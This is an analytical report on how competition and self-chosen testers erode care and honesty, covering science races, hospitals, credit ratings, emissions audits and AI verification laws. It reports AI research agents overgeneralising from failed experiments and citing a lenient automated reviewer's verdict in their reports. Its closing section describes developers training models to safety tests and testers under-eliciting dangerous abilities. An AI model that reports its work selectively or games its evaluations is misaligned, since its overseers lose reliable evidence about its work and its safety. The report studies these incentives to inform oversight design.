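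A company may slow down so that a rival can test an idea first. This cannot happen in Hill and Stein's model, where competitors can't see each other's progress. Waiting depends on companies learning of each other's failures, and the secrecy that Kao found makes that harder.

There is also evidence that competition can increase innovation. In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) compared British industries and found an inverted U, with innovation highest at a moderate level of competition. In their explanation, competition pushes companies with similar technology to innovate to get ahead of each other, but it discourages companies that have fallen behind because they have less to gain from catching up.

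They measured innovation by counting patents, giving more weight to those cited often by later patents. This is a poor measure of how well the research was done. An industry could produce more inventions while testing each one less thoroughly, or produce fewer without testing them any better. In *Competition and Innovation Revisited*, Garfinkel and Hammoudeh also criticise earlier research for adding up innovation across whole firms or industries, which hides what happens to individual projects.

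### The vaccine makers' pledge

On 8 September 2020, the heads of nine companies developing COVID-19 vaccines, including Pfizer, Moderna and AstraZeneca, made a joint public promise not to apply for approval or emergency authorisation until a Phase 3 trial had shown that their vaccine was safe and effective.

The vaccine makers had reasons to apply sooner. Russia had approved a vaccine in August without waiting for Phase 3 results, and President Trump wanted one before the November election. The head of the FDA had said he was willing to consider authorising a vaccine before its Phase 3 trial was complete.

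Pfizer and its partner BioNTech applied to the FDA on 20 November, after a trial with more than 40,000 participants found their vaccine about 95 percent effective. The pledge may not be the reason they waited. In October, the FDA had told companies to follow at least half of their participants for two months after the final dose, which would have ruled out an application before the election anyway.

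Several conditions made the promise easier to give and to keep. Only a few companies were in the lead, and each knew who the others were. None could break it secretly, because an application would soon become public. They also did not have to agree on what counted as an adequate trial, since the FDA had published its standards in June.

Companies also had little to lose by waiting. Governments had ordered doses from several companies in advance, and the world needed far more than any one of them could make, so a company that finished second would still sell its vaccine. Applying too early could have done great damage, because a harmful vaccine from one company might have made people refuse every company's vaccine.

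The companies kept racing in ways that did not weaken the trials. They overlapped stages of development they would normally have run one after another, and they manufactured doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked. If a vaccine had failed, they would have thrown its doses away.

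## Quality that can be judged and quality that cannot

According to premise 4, careless work on important problems goes unpunished and is hard to repair. Whether that is true depends largely on how soon anyone can tell careful work from careless work.

Some kinds of quality can be judged immediately. A computer can check every line of a formal mathematical proof, and the Protein Data Bank scores each structure when it arrives. Some flaws take years to appear. For example, a small trial may seem to show that a drug works until a large one contradicts it. Other flaws may never appear. If engineers predict that a nuclear waste repository will stay sealed for 10,000 years, nobody who funds or reviews the study will live to find out whether they were right.

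Visible quality discourages haste only if people reward it. Anyone could look up a protein structure's quality score, yet in the races Hill and Stein studied, the winners got more citations for structures no more accurate than the losers'. A team that expects this has less reason to spend three more months on a better score. When people can't see quality, they have to reward something else, such as the date of publication.

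### Paying for what an employer can measure

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmstrom and Milgrom asked how an employer should pay someone when the employer can measure only some parts of the job. Their main example was a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drill the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, writing and speech. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the critics could be right even if the tests were perfectly accurate, and that a fixed salary could be better than any bonus.

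These numbers are illustrative and do not come from their paper. A technician writes test reports, which take four hours each, and checks them. The share of her reports that are reliable rises steadily from zero with no checking to 100 percent with 20 hours of checking a week. For a fixed wage, she will work 40 hours a week and divide them however her employer asks, so the employer asks for 20 hours of writing and 20 of checking. The employer, who can count reports but can't judge them, then adds a bonus for every report.

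| Pay | Hours writing | Hours checking | Reports | Reliable reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 20 | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| Bonus, and she takes some pride in checking | 30 | 10 | 7.5 | 3.75 |
| Bonus, and she cares only about pay | 40 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

In the middle row, she still checks for ten hours a week out of pride, despite the bonus. Her employer sees 50 percent more reports but gets 25 percent fewer reliable ones.

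Holmstrom and Milgrom also worked out how large the bonus should be. If the employer can measure one task perfectly and the other not at all, the best bonus for an hour of the measured task is

B₁ − d × B₂

B₁ and B₂ are what another hour of the measured and unmeasured tasks would be worth to the employer, and d is how many hours the unmeasured task loses for each hour the measured one gains. Suppose writing is measured and checking is not, with B₁ at £20 and B₂ at £30. If each extra hour of writing takes half an hour from checking, the best bonus is £5. If it takes a full hour, the best bonus is minus £10, so the employer should discourage writing. If doing one task makes the other easier, d is negative and the bonus should be more than £20. Paying for measurable work therefore does harm only when the two tasks compete for time.

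Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to bonuses for speed. Home renovation often runs late, and the delays can badly disrupt a household, yet contracts with home builders seldom include a bonus for finishing on time. Contracts for commercial buildings often do. Their explanation is that commercial work is more standardised, so the buyer can specify and inspect its quality. A homeowner who can't do that would be paying the builder to rush. They admit another possible reason is that homeowners keep changing the plans, which would void any deadline.

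The extra credit for publishing first is also a bonus for finishing early, and on this argument it is safest in fields where readers can check the work. An employer can withdraw a bonus that is doing harm, but a university can't withdraw the credit for publishing first, because that credit comes from readers, journals and prize committees. Scientists in the structural genomics groups had little to gain from publishing first, so their incentives were close to those of workers on a fixed wage.

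Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend dividing jobs so that one person does the work that is easy to measure and another does the rest. A laboratory could pay one team by output and another a fixed salary to check the results. Their model explains why a reward for speed takes effort away from care, but it doesn't include rivals, so it doesn't show how much competition adds to the effect.

### Competition between English hospitals

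Hospitals in England's National Health Service (NHS) have competed in two periods, and the people choosing between hospitals had very different amounts of information in each. In 1991 the government created an internal market, in which hospitals competed for contracts to treat patients. It promoted competition until 1995, played it down over the next two years, and discouraged it after 1997. Hospitals competed mainly on price. Buyers could see how long patients waited but knew little about how good the treatment was.

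In *Competition and quality*, Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008) compared hospitals that faced different amounts of competition over this period, and judged quality by how many heart-attack patients died. Mordoh (2011) explains that researchers favour this measure because such deaths are fairly common and hard to hide, regulators already collect the figures, and a hospital has little chance to turn away the sickest patients in an emergency.

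Competition shortened waiting times, but hospitals with more competition had higher death rates. Propper and colleagues concluded that these hospitals had cut hidden aspects of quality in order to improve visible waiting times, as the multitask argument predicts.

The difference in deaths was not large. One estimate, from about five years into the internal market, is that the death rate was about one percentage point higher at hospitals with a good deal of competition than at those with fairly little. But the timing supports the link with competition. In an earlier version of the study, *Competition and Quality*, Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2003) found the widest gap around 1995, when the government was pushing competition hardest. They also pointed out that hospitals might have improved other services while emergency care got worse, since people having a heart attack do not shop around,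 and that overall quality could therefore have risen.

The government tried again in 2006, when it gave patients who needed planned treatment a choice of at least four hospitals. By then it was phasing in a national price for each treatment, so hospitals could no longer win patients by being cheaper. A public website with information on hospitals followed in 2007. In *Death by Market Power*, Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2013) compared hospitals before and after the reform increased competition, and found that competition saved lives without raising costs. By another estimate, heart-attack death rates after the reform fell about 0.3 percentage points a year faster where competition was one standard deviation stronger.

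A Health Foundation commentator objected that researchers studying the 2006 reform relied on routine hospital records, so they had to assume that heart attacks are easy to identify and that the death rates were fully adjusted for how ill the patients were. The commentator thought competition had a marginal benefit at best.

*Hospital competition and quality for non-emergency patients in the English NHS* (Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani, 2020) found that the reform lowered the quality of hip and knee replacements at hospitals with rivals, relative to those without. It studied planned operations because hospitals compete for these rather than for emergencies. For hip and knee replacements, it measured quality by how many patients had to return to hospital as an emergency within 28 days. Before the reform, 5.7 percent of hip patients did. The reform raised that rate by nearly 0.6 percentage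 points more at a hospital with an average number of rivals than at one with none. For knee replacements, the difference was 0.3 points, on a pre-reform rate of 1.9 percent. The reform had no effect on the quality of heart bypass operations.

| | Internal market of the 1990s | After the 2006 reform |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | Hospitals competed on price | Set nationally |
| Information about quality | Little | More, including a public website |
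| Heart-attack deaths where competition was stronger | Higher | Lower |
| Waiting times where competition was stronger | Shorter | Longer for hip and knee replacements |
| Emergency returns after hip and knee replacements | Not studied | Higher |

Moscelli and colleagues suggest that money explains the difference between operations. They roughly calculate that hospitals lost more on each hip or knee replacement than on each bypass, so hospitals had little incentive to attract more of those patients. They also found signs that doctors had shifted effort from planned operations to emergencies in the same specialty. Better information therefore did not lead hospitals to improve everything. Because prices and information changed at around the same time, comparing the two periods also can't separate their contributions to the improvement in heart-attack deaths.

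The hospital studies are only an analogy for research. A hospital does not lose its reward because another hospital treated a similar patient a week earlier, so the studies have no equivalent of being scooped. Hospitals also treat thousands of patients with the same condition, so a death rate can be calculated, whereas a research team may answer a question only once. The studies do support one part of the argument, that competition can push organisations to improve what others can see at the expense of what others can't.

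### How well scientists judge research

In research, the people in the position of the patient or the buyer are mostly other scientists, who review papers before publication. In 2014 and 2021, the AI conference NeurIPS tested how consistent its reviewers were by sending the same papers to two separate committees. According to the summary in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the committees made different decisions on roughly a quarter of the papers, and a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the papers that the first accepted.

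If two committees had each accepted 23 percent of papers at random, close to the real NeurIPS acceptance rate in 2014, they would have disagreed on 35 percent of the papers. The actual reviewers did better than that, but not by much. Some of their disagreement was about how new and important a paper was, on which careful readers may reasonably differ, rather than how well the work was done. Reviewers are also unlikely to catch every hidden shortcut, because NeurIPS asks them to examine a paper's core arguments but does not expect them to verify every line.

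Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, later tracked its papers. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), they reported no correlation between accepted papers' scores and their later citations, and some correlation for rejected papers. They concluded that the reviewers were good at recognising poor papers and bad at recognising good ones. Citations are a weak measure of care, so the result mainly shows that reviewers could not predict which papers would become influential.

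Flaws that reviewers miss can take years to come out. Steen, Casadevall and Fang (2013), in *Why Has the Number of Scientific Retractions Increased?*, examined 2,047 retracted papers in biomedicine and found that retraction came an average of 33 months after publication, long enough for a young scientist to use the paper to get a job. A journal also has no reason to retract a truthful paper just because its authors stopped work three months too early. The same researchers had found in 2012 that about two-thirds of retractions were for misconduct and about a fifth for honest error.

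Reviewers who know a question well can judge more confidently. Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents, programs that plan and carry out long tasks by themselves, the research questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a model made by Anthropic. Each had six days, $3,000 of model credit, and additional computing power for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed what the agents had written.

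The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. Many of their objections were about execution. One agent tried a few ways of detecting a problem from a model's internal workings, and when these failed, it concluded in its paper that no such method would work. The reviewer called this "a huge leap". No rival was hurrying the agents, and they finished with more than half of their credit unspent, so research can be careless even without competitive pressure.

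The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. There were also only two papers, both poor enough to make the decision easy, and both even exceeded the conference's page limit. Experts would find it harder to tell an adequate paper from an excellent one. Each review also needed someone who already knew the question in depth and could spend days on the answer, which conferences can't arrange for thousands of submissions.

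The agents also sent their drafts to automated reviewers. The experiment's built-in reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. A more lenient outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports. Human researchers can also report results selectively. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer could submit many machine-written papers to a conference and announce only the ones the conference accepted.

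### Rivals as checkers

Competition may cause careless work, but it also gives people a reason to expose it. A rival understands the problem, often has the right equipment, and may gain from showing that the first answer was wrong. A race can also provide an unplanned check. For example, the matching enzyme structures from Leiden and Irvine each gave readers a reason to trust the other. If important problems attract the most rivals, they should also attract the most checking, which would count against the claim that they get the most careless results.

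Lacetera and Zirulia's *The Economics of Scientific Misconduct* (2011) models how pressure to publish affects fraud. In the model, only the author knows whether a project succeeded, and an author whose project failed can fake the result. Other scientists can check the published paper, but checking takes effort. Strong pressure to publish makes faking more tempting, but it also makes others more willing to check, and the extra checking can reduce fraud overall.

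In their model, however, making checks easier may lead dishonest scientists to choose a different kind of project instead of becoming honest. Detected frauds are also unlikely to be typical of all fraud. If readers check striking claims more often than routine ones, for example, the known cases will mostly involve striking claims, however common fraud is among routine ones.

*Above a Swamp* (Kiri, Lacetera and Zirulia, 2018) extended the argument from fraud to low-quality work. In its model, doing careful research and checking someone else's both take effort, and some low-quality work always survives.

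A simple example, constructed for this report, shows why. Suppose that doing a project carefully takes an author an extra three months, and that being exposed as careless would harm her as much as losing 30 months. She will then cut corners if she thinks the chance of a check is below 10 percent. Suppose also that checking a paper takes a rival two months and always reveals any carelessness, and that the credit for exposing it is worth ten months to the rival. The rival will then check only if more than 20 percent of papers are careless. If every author were careful, nobody would gain by checking, and carelessness would become safe again. The two sides therefore balance when 20 percent of papers are careless and rivals check 10 percent of all papers.

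In this example, rewarding checkers works better than punishing authors. Doubling the credit for exposing a careless paper cuts the share of careless papers from 20 to 10 percent. Doubling the harm to the author leaves the share at 20 percent, because half as much checking is then enough to keep authors equally careful, and rivals check half as often.

Kiri, Lacetera and Zirulia reach a similar conclusion about rewarding verification, with two reservations. If many scientists could check a result, each may leave the work to someone else. And if checking becomes too common, some scientists may decide not to attempt new research. They also found that weakening the incentive to publish did not improve quality, which counts against the idea that less competition would by itself produce better work. They think it is a concern if nobody in a field finds bad research, because scientists there may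 not be checking each other's results.

Checking by rivals fails most obviously when the reward doesn't justify the effort. Rough protein structures, for example, took a lot of work to improve, and the first teams rushed even though others might later do better. Journals also tend to give little space to work that merely confirms an earlier result. The reward for exposing a shortfall is even smaller when the paper contains nothing false, because a scientist can build a reputation by uncovering fraud but hardly by showing that a competitor should have spent another month on refinement.

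Rivals also need to see the work to judge it. A competitor can repeat a published experiment from its description but usually can't inspect tests that a company keeps private. When two hurried teams skip the same step, their results may agree only because both made the same mistake.

People who depend on a result have a stronger motive to judge it than people who only read it. Clancy's *How bad is publish-or-perish for the quality of science?* describes a study by Bikard of 39 discoveries that university and industry scientists had made independently. Patents were 23 percent less likely to cite the university's paper than the industry paper on the same discovery. Inventors told Bikard that they trusted industry more because a company's mistakes are exposed when its product fails. They could have had other reasons, such as knowing the industry scientists better. Still, the finding suggests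 that some readers discount work they think is less careful, at least when their own project would fail if the work were wrong.

### When success is an accident that does not happen

Safety work is an extreme case because success means that an accident does not happen. An employer can see the same clean record from an engineer who prevented a failure and from one who was lucky.

Suppose careful work reduces a machine's chance of serious failure from 1 in 1,000 uses to 1 in 10,000. The table shows each version's chance of getting through a given number of uses without a serious failure, assuming that one use does not affect the next and conditions stay the same.

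| Number of uses | Careless version has no failures | Careful version has no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 90% |
| 3,000 | 5% | 74% |
| 10,000 | less than 0.01% | 37% |

After 100 uses, nine out of ten careless machines still have not failed. A buyer who starts out thinking the two versions equally likely would need to see about 3,270 uses without a failure to be 95 percent sure that a machine is the careful version. Even the careful version has a 28 percent chance of failing at least once in that many uses. If the machine failed exactly once, the buyer could be only about 65 percent sure that it was the careful version.

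The rarer a failure is, the more uses it takes to estimate its rate. Telling a rate of 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 100,000 takes about ten times as many uses as telling 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000. Rare failures often matter most because each one does so much damage.

How long the buyer has to wait depends on how often people use the machine. At thousands of uses a day, the 3,270 uses might take an afternoon, but at one use a week they would take 63 years. The uses also help only if they include the conditions in which the machine might fail. A buyer would learn little about how an aircraft behaves in a storm from ten thousand flights in good weather.

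A company under competitive pressure can therefore gain by skipping safety work. It can sell its product sooner, and for some time its record will probably look as good as a more careful company's. Customers can see the release date and the clean record but not how careful the company was, so the careful company can't easily charge more. The technician's bonus creates the same incentive, except that it rewards reports rather than early release. Rivals are little help in checking the work either, because they have no failure to point to and usually no access to it.

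A company that expects to pay for all the harm an accident would cause has a reason to prevent one, even if customers can't tell how careful it is. That reason weakens if the harm could far exceed the company's assets, since a bankrupt company can't pay the rest. It also weakens if managers expect to leave before an accident happens.

Testers can shorten the wait by deliberately making failure more likely. Suppose a harsh test raises both failure rates a hundredfold, to 1 in 10 for the careless machine and 1 in 100 for the careful one. The buyer would then need only 31 clean results to be 95 percent sure. But this works only if the machine that does better in the test is also safer in ordinary use. A manufacturer that knows what is in the test can prepare for it and neglect everything else.

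## Testers chosen and paid by the firms they test

A manufacturer that can choose who tests its product may not need to prepare for the test, because it can hire a lenient tester. Buyers who can't judge a product themselves often rely on a certifier, an outside body that inspects a product or firm and declares that it meets a standard. In many industries, the firm under inspection picks and pays the certifier, so a certifier that fails a client may lose that client to a more lenient one.

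Competition among certifiers can do harm even if the firms they inspect have no rivals. It differs from a priority race because no certifier gains by finishing first. But a firm racing to release a product has an extra reason to look for a quick, undemanding inspection.

### When reputation keeps a certifier strict

Certifiers also have a reason to be strict, since firms will normally pay for a certificate only while other people believe it. Whether that is enough to keep them strict depends on how likely a mistake is to be discovered and how much the certifier would then lose.

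Suppose a certifier has 20 equally profitable clients, one of which deserves to fail. If the certifier fails it, that client leaves and 19 remain. If the certifier passes it, all 20 stay unless someone exposes the mistake, in which case nobody trusts the certificates and the certifier loses its whole business. Failing the client is therefore more profitable only if the chance of exposure is above 5 percent. If a rival has already taken half of the certifier's clients, each remaining client is a larger share of the business, and the threshold rises to 10 percent. If exposure would also take ten years, and the certifier discounts future profits by 5 percent a year, the threshold rises to about 16 percent.

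A certifier without rivals can fail a client without losing its business, provided the client can't sell its product without a certificate. But buyers who stop trusting a monopolist have no other certifier to rely on, so its reputation may matter less. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, cite a theory by Hörner in which competition strengthens reputation for this reason. So theory alone doesn't settle whether having more certifiers makes inspections better or worse.

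Reputation is a weaker check on testers when the law makes their certificates valuable whether or not people trust them. For example, many pension funds are allowed to hold only bonds with a high enough credit rating, so a company that wants to borrow from them needs the rating even if well-informed investors doubt it.

### Credit ratings after a third agency grew

Credit rating agencies grade companies and their bonds by the risk of default. Investors once paid for the ratings, but borrowers have mostly paid since the 1970s, when cheap photocopying spread and made ratings easy to share. Investors want accurate ratings, while borrowers want high ones because these reduce the interest they pay.

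Two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), long dominated the market. A third, Fitch, then expanded, partly by buying smaller agencies. In the typical industry, it issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, its average share rose from 17 to 42 percent in real estate, but only from 12 to 15 percent in the main group of transport companies.

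Becker and Milbourn used this unevenness to test whether the two older agencies' ratings got worse where Fitch gained more ground. They examined ratings from 1995 to 2006 and found three changes:

- Ratings rose. When Fitch's share was one standard deviation (14 percentage points) higher, about one company in five had a rating one step higher. The estimate fell to about one in nine, and was only weakly significant, when they compared each company with itself over time and adjusted for its finances.
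- Ratings became less closely related to the interest rates that investors demanded on the bonds.
- Ratings became worse at predicting default. Where Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe. Where Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely. These figures come from one version of the analysis, and the data contained fewer than 200 defaults.

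Companies' accounts predicted default as well in the industries where Fitch grew fastest as they did elsewhere. This suggests that the ratings in those industries had got worse, not that default was harder to predict there. Fitch's growth was also unrelated to an industry's profits or its demand for debt.

Borrowers could not escape a harsh rating by taking their business elsewhere, because Moody's and S&P rated almost all American corporate bonds whether or not the borrower paid. Becker and Milbourn therefore think ratings got worse mainly because competition reduced the agencies' expected future profits, which made a good reputation less valuable. Reputation was already a weak restraint, because many bonds last ten or twenty years and few companies default.

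It is not settled whether competition causes credit rating agencies to inflate their ratings. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, used the same measure of competition to test whether agencies inflate ratings to win business or avoid doing so to protect their reputations. For government bonds, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found that S&P and Moody's ratings were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after another agency, DBRS, did. It also found that tougher regulation weakened any tendency to inflate ratings.

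Competition seems to have helped in some related markets. Becker and Milbourn cite one study that found ratings of insurance companies became more informative after a second agency entered, and another that found benefits from competition among analysts who forecast company results. Corporate bond ratings lack two safeguards that these forecasts have. The analysts' income comes indirectly from investors who use the forecasts, and everyone soon learns whether a forecast was right.

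### Car inspections in New York

New York State requires drivers to have their cars' emissions tested and licenses private garages to do the tests. Drivers choose the garage and want their cars to pass, while the people who breathe the exhaust have no say in the choice. The state fixes the price of a test, so garages can't compete by charging less.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages and other testing stations from 2007 to 2010. About 93 percent of cars passed. Each additional station within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points, so roughly one in every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed was passed. The first rival had the largest effect, but pass rates kept rising until a station had five or six rivals.

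Garages had a financial reason to be lenient. Drivers whose cars failed the test were 11 percent less likely to return the next year, and a regular customer could be worth thousands of dollars in repairs.

Bennett and colleagues could not observe cheating directly, and higher pass rates might have had an innocent cause, such as better repairs in busy areas. Several comparisons count against this:

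- Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a police department or a university, did not pass more cars when they had other stations nearby. They had no customers to lose.
- Rivals raised pass rates for cars built before 2001 but had almost no effect on newer ones. A mechanic can hide a fault by erasing the records in a car's computer, and the rules made this trick much easier to use on the older cars.
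- Rivals had no clear effect on pass rates for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages.

New garages responded to each nearby rival about four times as strongly as established garages did. They had few loyal customers and could not attract more with a low introductory price. This weakens the case for expecting new entrants to raise standards, because the newest certifier may be the one that most needs to please its clients.

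The effect of each rival was small, but it occurred even though the state actively policed its testing stations. In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 audits, some of them undercover, and it revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

### Assigning auditors at random in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to fix the problem comes from Gujarat, India, where highly polluting factories must hire a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports on a two-year trial with 473 factories, conducted with the state's pollution regulator.

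The existing system had safeguards. The regulator recertified auditors every two years and could strike them off for false reports, and no audit firm could work for the same factory for more than three years in a row. Auditors still competed hard for clients. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although doing one properly cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile factory. Some auditors probably did not take all the measurements they reported.

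When the state fixed the price of a test in New York, garages competed by being lenient. In Gujarat, where the price was not fixed, competition drove it below the cost of honest work. So neither fixing the price nor leaving it to the market is enough by itself to make testers reliable.

The researchers randomly chose about half of the factories for a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
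2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

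Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than implausibly clean ones. The new system reduced false passes by about 80 percent. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at factories in the new one, so replacing bad auditors with better ones can't explain the improvement.

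The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest factories cut their emissions. Capping the highest readings reduces this estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, because a few factories under the old system were extremely dirty. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues explain that the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, so those factories had the most to fear from an honest report.

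#### Which part of the reform worked

The trial shows that the four parts worked in combination, but not how much of the improvement came from taking the choice of auditor away from the factory. Every factory in the new system also had central payment and repeat readings, and the sample was too small to test each part separately.

The evidence on the individual parts is weaker. Reported pollution at factories in the new system jumped at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began, but did not jump at the other factories. This suggests that the bonus had its own effect, although something else may have changed at the same time. Tentative evidence also suggests that auditors under the old system reported more accurately after a college rechecked one of their factories.

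Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the reform depends on the others. A factory could still bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody repeated the readings. Repeat readings would help less if factories chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still attract clients. Auditors who are paid less than the work costs will be tempted to skip it, no matter who appoints them. This is plausible, but the trial did not test it.

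The trial shows that testers can become much more honest when their income no longer depends on pleasing the firm they test. But it also did not vary how many auditors competed for each factory, so it is not a direct test of competition.

### Paying an auditor to find nothing

Rewarding an auditor for each violation it finds can fail to encourage honesty, as Bova et al. (2024) show in *Both eyes open* using a mathematical model of AI auditing. In the model, an auditor first decides whether to invest in good tools and staff. AI companies see its choice and then decide whether to take safety precautions. If a well-equipped auditor leads its clients to take precautions, it has no violations to find and earns no reward, so it can't recover its investment.

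Bova et al. recommend that governments pay auditors unless there is evidence that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have found. Suppose a good audit costs £100,000 more than a superficial one, and a superficial auditor's mistake has a 50 percent chance of coming to light. The auditor will do the good audit if the fee at stake is above £200,000. If the chance is only 10 percent, the fee must be above £1 million. The scheme therefore needs a government that can discover what auditors missed. In Gujarat, the repeat readings revealed this within a couple of weeks. Paying auditors this way will have little effect if missed dangers come to light only through rare accidents.

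### Verification laws for AI

American legislators have begun to create a role for private certifiers of AI, usually called independent verification organisations. In the proposals, a government sets safety outcomes and licenses these organisations to check whether developers achieve them. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces the idea to the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who calls it a "regulatory market", and to Dean Ball, whose version the nonprofit Fathom turned into model legislation.

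California has adopted a version of this. Governor Gavin Newsom approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* reports that the bill directed the state to set up a framework for qualifying and designating outside organisations that assess AI models and their safeguards. Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, the same day. CIO Dive reports that it creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

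In spring 2026, Connecticut passed a law creating a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five verification organisations. Their certification would help a developer in court but would not fully protect it from liability. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act would go further by requiring the largest developers to hire licensed organisations to audit their risk management and report to federal officials.

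AI Frontiers objects that under these frameworks a developer would typically choose and pay the state-approved tester that examines it. A developer in Connecticut could then compare as many as five organisations and avoid the strictest. Official approval did not prevent leniency by garages in New York or auditors in Gujarat.

Losing a client may also hurt AI certifiers more. Only a few companies develop the most advanced models, so one of them could provide a large share of a certifier's income. In the earlier example, a certifier with 20 clients should be strict if the chance of exposure is above 5 percent, but with five clients that threshold rises to 20 percent. If certification helps a developer in court, developers will want it even when the public does not trust it much.

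A tester might not need to cheat to be lenient. A New York garage had to falsify a test to pass a dirty car, because the state had set the standard. AI Frontiers describes a version of SB 813 in which private organisations would set the standards, and developers that met them would gain protection from lawsuits. A certifier could then attract clients by writing an easy standard. The bill changed considerably before it passed. *SB 813* (2026), the July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, covers a version that concerned a state commission and AI safety standards.

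### The case for private testers

Supporters of private verification argue that legislators and government agencies understand advanced AI less well than the companies that build it, and that fixed rules soon become outdated. They say private testers are closer to the technology and that competition gives them a reason to improve their methods. Cost is also a problem for any system of inspection. Bova et al. point out that the audits that give direct evidence of danger are the most expensive and probably need the kind of talent and experience found in large AI companies.

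These are good reasons to use private experts, but not to let developers choose them. Gujarat's auditors were private firms under both systems, and they reported more honestly when someone other than the firms they audited assigned and paid them. AI developers could likewise pay into a central fund, so that taxpayers wouldn't bear the cost and no developer could reward a particular tester.

A better argument for letting developers choose their testers is that a tester may need to see unreleased models and confidential records, and a developer will probably cooperate more readily with people it has picked and trusts. An assigned tester would need a legal right to see this material and a strict duty to keep it confidential. Random assignment also requires several competent testers, so it would not work if only one organisation could judge whether a model would help someone make a biological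 weapon.

Repeat checks could be easier for AI than for factories, because a second team can run the same test on an identical copy of a model, while a factory's emissions can change between visits. If the two teams' results differ by more than chance allows, the first team would need to explain why. This would catch a tester who misreported a result or ran the test carelessly, but it would not reveal that the test itself misses the danger.

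AI Frontiers would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a model's risk has to pay when the model causes harm, whereas a lenient certifier loses only its reputation. Insurers also compete for customers, but one that wins them by charging too little will eventually lose money on claims.

Relying on insurers works best for harms that are common enough for them to estimate and small enough for them to cover. Like a developer, an insurer can't pay out more than it has, so one with £1 billion in assets has little reason to distinguish a £5 billion disaster from a £50 billion one. Insurers also can't sensibly price a danger that has never occurred without some other way to estimate it, so they too would depend on tests that show how a model will behave in use.

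## Passing a safety test and being safe

AI developers often don't know what a new model can do until they test it, because its abilities emerge during training. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how a typical safety evaluation looks for dangerous abilities. Testers list the ways the model could cause serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. They then design proxy tasks, which stand in for the dangerous ones, and try to get the model to do them. If the model succeeds, its developers withhold it or stop training it until they have dealt with the risk.

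In Hill and Stein's model of scientific races, a scientist's credit depends on the quality of her work as well as on whether she is first, so she loses some credit by stopping early. But a developer that only needs to pass a safety test gains nothing by scoring above the pass mark, and it gains as much from a pass that overstates the AI model's safety as from one that reflects it. Apart from the test, fear of lawsuits or a damaged reputation may still make the developer careful.

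In *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024) consider a simple case in which a regulator bars every AI model below a safety threshold and allows the rest. They prove that if more safety always costs more, each developer spends exactly enough to reach the threshold, or stays out if access to the market is worth less than that.

### Training to the test and weak elicitation

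In some tests, such as those measuring how often a model refuses to help with a crime, a high score is good. Developers may be tempted to train to these tests, which means improving what a test measures while neglecting what it leaves out. Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Strategic Evaluation* that a developer can do this without seeing any of the questions in advance. If it knows that a test covers only requests in English, it can make the model safer in English and ignore every other language. The score is then accurate for English but gives little information about the model's safety in other languages.

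In tests for dangerous abilities, a low score is good, so testers may be tempted to put little effort into elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a finding by Apollo Research, an AI evaluation organisation, that models which fail a task without tools often succeed when testers give them better support. The paper argues that a claim about a model's abilities is really a claim about the test set-up unless it includes details of the elicitation.

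Suppose a model has a dangerous ability, and each week of work gives the testers a 20 percent chance of finding a way to bring it out. If they stop after two weeks, the model has a 64 percent chance of passing. If they continue for ten weeks, the chance is 11 percent. An extra week may improve a scientist's result, but here it delays the release and makes a pass less likely. If the model lacks the ability, the extra week only causes delay. Either way, the developer has a reason to stop testing early, and a tester whose income depends on pleasing the developer has much the same reason.

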